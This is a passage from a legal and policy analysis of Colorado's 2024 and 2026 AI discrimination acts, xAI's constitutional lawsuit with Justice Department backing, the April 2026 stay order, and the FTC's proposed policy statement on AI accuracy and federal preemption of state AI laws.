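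Civil-rights groups had answered the administration's theory before it reached court. Frazier's point that the 2024 act required nobody to alter outputs answers the claim that the act directly compelled such changes, but not the claim that it created an incentive to make them. Colorado could have weakened the incentive claim by writing the business-necessity defence into the act.

The second count gets more support from *Students for Fair Admissions* (2023), in which the Supreme Court struck down the use of race in admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina. The ruling leaves governments very little room to favour racial preferences, even well-meant ones, but it did not forbid measuring outcomes or choosing neutral criteria. In 2024 the Court declined to review an appeals court's decision upholding race-neutral admissions rules at a selective public high school in Virginia,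 which had adopted them partly to increase diversity. That refusal left the decision in place but set no precedent.

Colorado's main defense of the exemption would have been that the Equal Protection Clause binds governments, not private firms, and that a state may leave some private conduct out of a statute. The exemption did not legalize anything that Title VII or Colorado's older discrimination law forbade. In *Reitman v. Mulkey* (1967), however, the Supreme Court struck down a California measure that protected landlords' freedom to discriminate, because it encouraged private discrimination. An important difference is that California, unlike Colorado, had wiped out existing protections. Still, when a state gives diversity as a reason for lighter treatment, a judge may well ask for a justification, and the 2024 act contained no findings to provide one.

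xAI took the argument further and said that it could escape liability by building a model devoted to diversity. That is wrong. The exemption covered only systems used for the sole purpose of widening a pool, which could hardly describe a general-purpose chatbot.

The second count was therefore stronger, but winning it might have achieved little. A court could have struck out the exemption and left the rest of the act standing. The first count threatened much more, because its logic would also apply to Title VII. After *Louisiana v. Callais*, the present Supreme Court may be more receptive to that logic than the older cases suggest.

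### The order of April 27

On the day the Justice Department intervened, all three parties asked the court to put the case on hold, and Bloomberg Government reports that they pointed to the possibility of a new state law. Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung agreed on April 27. The order, which the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse reproduces, has these main terms:

- The attorney general may not begin enforcement, or even an investigation, over violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction. This covers the 2024 act and any replacement from the same legislative session.
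- xAI must make that request, and amend its complaint if necessary, within 28 days after the state finally adopts rules under either act.
- All other deadlines wait until the court has ruled on the request.

The order bars the attorney general from acting on violations committed during the protected period, even after that period ends. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* treats the order as protection for xAI, but the text bars enforcement without naming a beneficiary, so on its face it covers every firm. Other companies would still take some risk in relying on it, because it came out of an agreement among the parties to one lawsuit. The order does not stop a rejected applicant from suing under Colorado's ordinary discrimination law.

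The order also was not a ruling in xAI's favor on the Constitution. The magistrate judge reasoned that a pause would save money and harm nobody, and that no one opposed it. Weiser has not had to file an answer to the complaint. As of mid-November, the only later docket entries concerned a lawyer's withdrawal from the case.

### The 2026 act

Polis signed the replacement on May 14. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) regulates automated decision-making technology that "materially influences" a consequential decision, meaning that its output is more than a trivial factor and affects the result. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) describes it as a law about transparency and consumer rights. The main differences are these:

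| Subject | 2024 act | 2026 act |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing discrimination | Duty of reasonable care | No such duty |
| Diversity exemption | Yes | None |
| Deployer's paperwork | Risk programme and yearly impact assessments | Records kept for three years |
| Developer's paperwork | Included an account of bias testing | Intended uses, types of training data, known limits and risks |
| Notice before a decision | Yes | Yes, though a prominent public notice is enough |
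| Explanation of a rejection | Principal reasons | Plain account of the decision and the tool's role, within 30 days |
| Correction | Wrong personal data | Wrong personal data, but not scores or predictions |
| Human review | If technically feasible | If commercially reasonable |
| Firms with under 50 employees | Partly exempt | No exemption |

The new act defines human review more strictly. The reviewer must have training, authority to overrule the decision and access to the main evidence, and may not simply default to the tool's output.

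Suppose the hiring tool from the earlier example rejects an applicant from group B because of a two-year gap in her work history. The employer must tell her that the tool influenced the decision. She can ask which tool it was and what kinds of data it used, correct a wrong date, and request human review, but she cannot demand a correction of the score. The act does not require anyone to check whether the deduction for gaps excludes group B applicants more often than group A applicants. To prove that it does, she would probably have to sue and obtain the other applicants' results through the court.

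If she does sue, the 2026 act makes clear that developers as well as deployers may be liable under state anti-discrimination law when a tool materially influences a decision. *Mobley v. Workday* had left developers' liability to arguments about agency. Courts must divide fault between the developer and the deployer, and a developer is liable only if the deployer used the tool in a way the developer intended, marketed or agreed to. Compliance with the act is not a defence to a discrimination claim. The act also voids contract terms that shift the cost of a firm's own discrimination to the other party, and Holland & Knight (2026) advised firms to review their AI contracts at once.

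The act creates no disparate-impact test, so plaintiffs can bring only the claims that existing law allows. Only the attorney general can enforce the new duties on notice, correction and review. Until 2030, the attorney general must usually give firms 60 days to fix a violation that can be fixed, unless it was knowing or repeated.

PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) describes a shift towards the real-world outcomes of AI systems. That is a fair description of how the act handles liability, but the act retreats on prevention because firms no longer have to look for discriminatory outcomes before somebody complains.

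The new act drops both the exemption and the duty that supposedly drove firms to calibrate by race, which leaves the federal case with little to challenge. To maintain its theory, the Justice Department would have to attack Colorado's general discrimination law or argue that the notice and human-review requirements amount to compulsion. xAI's position is also weaker. It had complained that the 2024 act might cover a judge's spreadsheet of applicants' names and grades, but the new act excludes tools that only organise information for people to review. It also excludes chatbots that nobody markets for consequential decisions and whose terms forbid such use. Grok's consumer terms already contain such a ban, but its business terms do not. The objections to compelled disclosure and to regulation across state lines could survive in a narrower form.

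### Who wanted the change

Colorado officials had tried to change the 2024 act from the beginning. Polis signed it "with reservations", worried about its effect on the technology industry and about a patchwork of state rules. Weeks later he, Weiser and the act's sponsor, Senator Robert Rodriguez, promised to revise it. In May 2025 Polis and Weiser joined members of Congress and Denver's mayor in asking for a delay until January 2027. Weiser called the act "really problematic" that August. xAI cited these statements in its complaint, along with warnings from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce and other business groups that the act would stifle innovation.

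Weiser thought that the 2024 act needed fixing, but that Colorado should be the one to fix it. He said he would challenge the December order if Washington withheld money from Colorado over the act. By September 2026 he had filed or joined 80 lawsuits against the Trump administration, according to the Colorado Attorney General's *Defending Colorado* (2026).

These local objections shaped the content of the 2026 act more than federal pressure did. A bill in the August 2025 special session would have replaced most of the 2024 act with lighter transparency rules. Polis convened a working group that October, two months before the December order. On March 17, 2026, three weeks before xAI sued, the group published a proposal that dropped the duty to mitigate algorithmic discrimination.

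Federal pressure may have affected the replacement bill's timing. FastDemocracy's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) records that legislators introduced it on May 1, a week after the Justice Department intervened, and that it passed both chambers by May 9. That was fast after two years of failure, but the session was about to end and the old act would have taken effect on June 30, so legislators had reason to hurry anyway. Rodriguez also sponsored the new bill, and CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* reports broad bipartisan support. Federal criticism continued after the repeal. *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) reports that a new federal proposal in July still named the 2024 act.

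EPIC, a privacy organisation, joined the Consumer Federation of America and the children's advocacy group Fairplay in urging Colorado to strengthen the rules that would implement the 2026 act. Now that the duty of care is gone, the act's value to a rejected applicant depends largely on how much an explanation must contain and how serious a human review must be.

### The rules and the position in December

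The act requires the attorney general to adopt rules on explanations, correction and human review by January 1, 2027. Weiser's office published a first draft on August 11. That draft set detailed standards for "materially influences" and extended duties to firms between the original developer and the deployer in the supply chain (Byte Back, 2026). A revised draft followed on October 6.

At the public hearing on October 26, technology, banking and other business groups asked for more time and warned of conflicts with existing laws, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*. The attorney general's office had offered to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while firms adjusted. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) replied for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce that such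 a promise is not binding, and asked for at least twelve months after the final rules. The court's stay, which does bind the attorney general, already gives firms part of what the Chamber wanted.

*A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) confirmed that in late November the act was still due to take effect on January 1. Weiser's office does not appear to have adopted final rules by early December. If it adopts them on December 31, xAI will have until January 28 to seek an injunction, and the ban on enforcement will last until two weeks after the court rules. By then Jena Griswold, Colorado's secretary of state, will have taken over the case. Law360's *What To Know About Colo. AG-Elect Jena Griswold* reported that she was elected attorney general in November.

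## From July 2026: the FTC proposal and the limits of preemption

The lawsuit in Colorado rests on the Constitution, while the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is relying on consumer-protection law. In a policy statement proposed on July 1, 2026, seven weeks after Colorado replaced its act, the commission argued that some state AI laws conflict with the federal ban on deceiving consumers. The December order had called for such a statement within 90 days (Moriarty 2026, *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction*), so the proposal came nearly four months late.

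### How the argument runs

Section 5 of the FTC Act bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something material, meaning something that would affect the consumer's choices. In the FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), the commission applies that test in five steps:

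1. AI companies tell the public, "explicitly and implicitly", that their systems try to produce the best output they can. PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026) notes that the commission's evidence is mostly advertising, such as Anthropic's description of Claude as "safe, accurate, and secure".
2. Users therefore expect accuracy. The commission cites a figure that over 90% of them do no further fact-checking.
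3. A company that deliberately steers its system towards some other aim, without telling users, is likely to mislead them.
4. Trying to comply with a state law does not excuse the deception.
5. A state law that requires a firm to deceive its customers "obviously conflicts" with Section 5, in the words that Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services* quotes. Federal law therefore displaces it to the extent of the conflict.

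The first three steps apply ordinary deception law to a new product. The commission's example is a company that secretly trains a model to "correct" historical injustices when it answers factual questions. The proposal excludes hallucinations, the errors that models make because of technical limits. IAPP's *Consumers deserve the truth about AI systems* quotes a passage in which the commission says a chatbot may balance accuracy against brevity and clarity, or put entertainment first if the user asks. But the commission does not say how to distinguish routine safety training from ideological steering.

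### A conflict that disclosure can cure

Under the proposal, a company can avoid deception by being truthful about its model's aims. It must make clear that it is putting other objectives ahead of those that users requested or would expect, according to the text reprinted in Compliance Alliance's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). According to Arnold & Porter's *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026), a notice buried in the terms of service may not be enough, nor may a single notice that later marketing obscures.

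This cure badly weakens the fifth step. If the vendor of the hiring tool from the earlier sections drops the deduction for gaps in a work history because it worries about liability in Colorado, it can tell every employer that buys the tool what it changed and why. The vendor then deceives no employer and obeys both laws. The laws would conflict only if Colorado required the change and also forbade the vendor to disclose it. The 2026 act doesn't forbid disclosure, and it already requires developers to document their tools for the firms that use them.

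If the vendor secretly added points to group B's scores while advertising the tool as the most accurate on the market, the FTC could fairly call that deceptive. But Colorado does not require such an adjustment, and Title VII forbids employers to adjust test scores by race.

The commission could fall back on a looser kind of conflict, which courts sometimes find when a state law obstructs a federal law's purpose even though a firm could obey both. Arnold & Porter suggests the commission might argue that state liability pushes developers to alter outputs in ways that are hard to disclose fully. That argument has some force for a general-purpose chatbot, where one change in training can affect a vast range of unrelated answers. It is much weaker for a tool that scores job applicants and comes with documentation, because a clear notice prevents the deception that Section 5 exists to stop.

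It is still unclear how much a notice must contain. Arnold & Porter asks whether a company could simply state that its outputs are designed to comply with anti-discrimination law. If it could, the notice would remove nearly all of the conflict.

### The proposal and the 2026 act

The commission applies its argument to the 2026 act as well as the repealed one. PPC Land reports that the commission concedes in a footnote that Colorado "materially revised" its law, but adds that the new version "poses many of the same concerns". The main concern is liability. According to the law firm Spencer Fane, the commission sees no difference between the two acts on this point because the new one could also hold AI companies liable for discrimination that results from their customers' use of a product.

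That reading leaves out most of what changed. Colorado dropped the duty of care, and the provision the commission cites divides fault under anti-discrimination laws the state already had. If liability under those laws conflicts with Section 5, so does the liability Workday faces under Title VII. Congress passed both statutes, and it is unlikely to have banned unjustified disparate impact in Title VII while making compliance with that ban deceptive under Section 5.

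The FTC goes further in its announcement, saying that Colorado's law "appears to coerce" companies into altering outputs to advance the state's "ideological objectives", but it identifies no provision that does so.

The comment period closed on July 31. CyberScoop's *The FTC wants to regulate AI for ideological bias* reported in August that the commission had received more than 300 comments, most of them critical, and was still considering the plan.

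### Support for the proposal

America First Legal, a conservative group founded by the White House adviser Stephen Miller, urged the commission to adopt the statement "in full". According to CyberScoop, the group argued that OpenAI and Anthropic have programmed their models to treat progressive values as neutral truths. It said a reasonable consumer who had read the companies' advertising would not expect that.

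The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a national-security think tank, called the proposal "an important step" in its comment, *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026), and asked the commission to add a duty to tell users when an answer relies heavily on the state media of foreign adversaries. The comment does not discuss state AI laws. Leah Siskind, the foundation's own AI fellow, told CyberScoop that the commission was stretching Section 5 "well beyond its traditional role".

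In *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission’s Proposed Policy Statement*, Sayyed (2026) agreed that people who rely on AI for consequential decisions deserve to know when a system pursues aims they would not expect. He wrote that parts of the proposal rest on settled principles, while others depart from the commission's usual analysis.

Several audits described earlier found that language models favoured black and female candidates. An employer that bought such a screener because the vendor promised it would pick the best applicant would have good reason to complain. The supporters are right about this, and the critics mostly overlook it. But the preference is a reason to police advertising and doesn't support the preemption argument, because state law is very unlikely to have caused it.

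### The objections

Civil-rights groups and free-market groups both invoke the First Amendment, but they disagree about Colorado. Purnell and Thierer (2026), in *Comments of the R Street Institute*, agree with the administration that Colorado overstepped and that a patchwork of state rules burdens national companies. They count more than 1,800 pending AI bills, most of them in the states. They still oppose the FTC's proposal because they see a state ordering firms to build in an ideology as quite different from a firm choosing one. They argue that to enforce its policy, the FTC would have to compare a company's stated outlook with its code and outputs, and so decide whether the company had described its own opinions honestly. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, partly agrees with the commission about state laws but warns against making it an arbiter of truth.

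Purnell and Thierer compare chatbots with video games, which can express political values without disclosing them. The comparison is strained because people use chatbots, but rarely video games, for medical advice. Their fear that later administrations would use the same power against those administrations' opponents is harder to dismiss. CyberScoop found that more than half a dozen of the proposal's footnotes mention Anthropic, many as examples of ideological bias. One mentions Grok, for its advertising, although Elon Musk has publicly admitted intervening when Grok's answers upset him.

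The ACLU (2026) distinguishes speech from conduct. It treats a developer's choices about what a chatbot will say as editorial decisions, like the content rules of social media platforms that the Supreme Court discussed in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024). It treats decisions about hiring, credit and housing as conduct. In *Pittsburgh Press* (1973), the Court let a city stop a newspaper from sorting job advertisements by sex because the discrimination the ads furthered was illegal. On this view, a state may regulate a screening tool even where the FTC may not regulate a chatbot's opinions. The distinction is less clear when an employer asks a general-purpose chatbot to rank résumés, but a state can still regulate what the employer does with the ranking.

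*Comments of Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future* (2026), by those two groups and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, likewise raises free speech and the limits of the commission's power. EFF summarised the first objection by saying that the government "may not install itself as the arbiter of truth". The commission will probably answer that the First Amendment does not protect misleading commercial claims. That is correct for a false advertisement, but the argument is weaker when the claim is as vague as "truth-seeking".

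A second objection, from EPIC's *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2026), is that reasonable consumers expect companies to obey the law, including laws against discrimination, so a company that does so misleads nobody. The ACLU finds support for this in the proposal itself, where the commission concedes that consumers would not expect output that the First Amendment clearly does not protect. The First Amendment does not protect unlawful discrimination in hiring.

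This argument is persuasive for a firm that removes an unjustified barrier, but less so for a cautious firm that goes beyond what the law requires, since its customers may not expect that. The polls that the two groups cite don't settle the matter, because they measure what people want rather than what they assume a product already does. EPIC cites a Leadership Conference survey in which 75% of respondents supported making companies prove that their tools do not discriminate, and the ACLU cites a British survey in which 91% said that AI should treat people fairly.

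EPIC also cites Section 5 against the commission. A practice is "unfair" if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. EPIC argues that a biased screening tool probably meets this test, because rejected tenants and job applicants rarely choose the software. In 2023 the FTC brought a case of this kind against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, whose facial-recognition system had wrongly flagged customers as likely shoplifters. The FTC said the harm fell especially on black, Asian, Latino and female customers. Rite Aid settled, so the case does not show that a court would accept the theory.

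The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law (2026) and eight other rights groups asked the commission to withdraw the proposal. Massachusetts and 20 other jurisdictions, including Colorado, accepted in a comment that AI companies may have to answer for their public claims, but said that the commission misunderstands both the technology and the law (State Attorneys General, 2026). Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Michael Lawler, a Republican, asked how the commission would protect efforts to prevent discrimination, but also wrote that companies "must not falsify facts in the name of fairness."

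### What can preempt a state law

Under the Constitution, valid federal law overrides state law. Congress can override state law expressly, by saying so in a statute. It can also do so by implication, as Tech Policy Press' *The FTC’s AI Preemption Authority Is Limited* explains, either by regulating a whole field, such as nuclear safety, or by passing a law that conflicts with a state's. Section 5 can preempt a state law only if the two conflict. It has no preemption clause, and it plainly does not occupy its field, because every state has its own consumer-protection law and the FTC often works with the states that enforce them.

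A federal agency can preempt state law too, if Congress has given it power to make binding rules and it uses that power properly. The FTC did this in the 1980s, when its Credit Practices Rule banned certain harsh debt-collection terms that some states allowed. IAPP's *Can the FTC preempt state AI laws* recounts that a federal appeals court upheld the rule because it displaced state law only where the two directly conflicted. A similar rule on AI would need evidence, public hearings and a reasoned justification that could survive in court. The December order asked only for a policy statement, which is not binding.

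The ACLU relies on *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), in which the Supreme Court gave no weight to a federal agency's bare claim of preemption. Diana Levine lost an arm after a clinic injected an anti-nausea drug in a risky way, and she sued the manufacturer under state law for inadequate warnings. The Food and Drug Administration had approved the label and had declared, in the introduction to a regulation, that its approval preempted such suits. The Court found that the manufacturer could have complied with both state and federal law by strengthening its warning. An AI vendor that can add a disclosure is in much the same position. ICLE, a law-and-economics research centre sceptical of heavy regulation, also concludes that state AI laws generally do not make it impossible to comply with the FTC Act.

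A president cannot override state law by order alone. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court held that President George W. Bush could not, by memorandum, make Texas courts set aside the state's procedural rules to comply with an international judgment, because neither Congress nor the Constitution had given him that authority.

The FTC proposal could still matter. If a state law did conflict with Section 5, Section 5 itself would preempt that law, and a firm could raise that defence in court. The commission could also sue a vendor for deception, and EPIC fears that this threat alone will discourage firms from obeying state law. But the FTC usually cannot collect civil penalties for a first deception that breaks no specific rule, whereas Colorado can seek up to $20,000 for each violation. A well-advised vendor would therefore obey Colorado's law and tell its customers what it had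 done.

In employment law, Title VII is a further obstacle to the administration because it expressly preserves state discrimination laws, including stricter ones, unless they require or permit something that Title VII forbids. Title VII would therefore already preempt a state law that ordered employers to add points by race, but neither of Colorado's acts did that.

### The December order's other steps

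The Commerce Department's list of "onerous" state laws was due by March 11, 2026. The list cannot repeal any law, even if a state loses broadband money because of it. The money comes from a programme that Congress created in 2021, and the order applies only to what is left after states pay to build networks. An agency needs authority from Congress to attach conditions to a grant, and courts require those conditions to be clear when a state accepts the money. The 2021 statute contains nothing about AI regulation.

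In September 2025, before the order, the Federal Communications Commission had asked about preemption in an inquiry, a step that only gathers views. Robinson+Cole's *State AG’s Oppose FCC’s Efforts to Preempt State Laws Regulating AI* reports that 23 attorneys general, including those of Tennessee and Utah as well as Colorado, replied on December 17 that the agency lacked the authority. Even a valid federal disclosure standard would more naturally displace state disclosure rules than a state ban on discrimination.

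### Congress

Congress could end much of the dispute by expressly preempting state AI laws, but it has repeatedly declined to. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill with a ten-year ban on enforcing many of these laws, and Senator Ted Cruz championed a version in the Senate. Seventeen Republican governors objected, and on July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. Supporters tried again that autumn through the annual defence bill, over the protests of 36 attorneys general, but Republican leaders dropped the effort in early December. President Trump signed the December order about a week later.

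The White House then published a framework for federal legislation in March 2026, which EPIC criticised as protecting AI companies instead of people. As of the end of July, Congress had passed no law preempting state AI legislation, according to EPIC. The proposals now attracting attention have a different focus. In early December 2026, Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* described three bills that would set up a federal regulator for the most advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None had become law by then, and none would override stronger state laws.

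### Other states' laws

Illinois and California now have more at stake than Colorado. Since January 1, 2026, Illinois has forbidden employers to use AI that has the effect of discriminating against workers or applicants, regardless of intent. California's employment rules, in force since October 2025, apply the state's disparate-impact test to automated hiring tools and treat an employer's bias testing as relevant to its defence. The Justice Department's equal-protection argument would threaten both states' rules, as well as Title VII. The FTC's argument should fail against both, as it should in Colorado, because a vendor can disclose what it changed.

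New York City's Local Law 144 is harder to fit into either theory. It requires employers to have automated hiring tools independently audited each year and to publish the results, but it sets no passing score. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.6 and keep using the tool. The Justice Department might say that publicity creates pressure to calibrate by race, though less than a lawsuit would. The FTC could hardly call this deception, since the law requires employers to disclose more. The ACLU also cites privacy laws in Alabama and Florida that let people opt out of some automated processing, and these laws do not depend on differences between groups.

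Texas's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 1, 2026, takes the approach the administration prefers. It prohibits developing or deploying AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully, and it provides that disparate impact alone does not prove intent. The equal-protection argument does not affect this law.

Taken literally, the FTC's argument implies that any law that makes a model less accurate compels deception, and this would include Texas's law. Texas forbids lenders to use race deliberately, so if race slightly improved a lender's predictions of default, the lender would have to accept a less accurate model. Discrimination law has long had this effect. In *Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978), an employer charged women more for their pensions because women live longer on average. The Supreme Court held that Title VII forbade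 this, even though the statistic was true. A defender of Texas's law could reply that borrowers already expect lenders to obey the law and leave race out, and EPIC and the ACLU make the same argument about Colorado's law.
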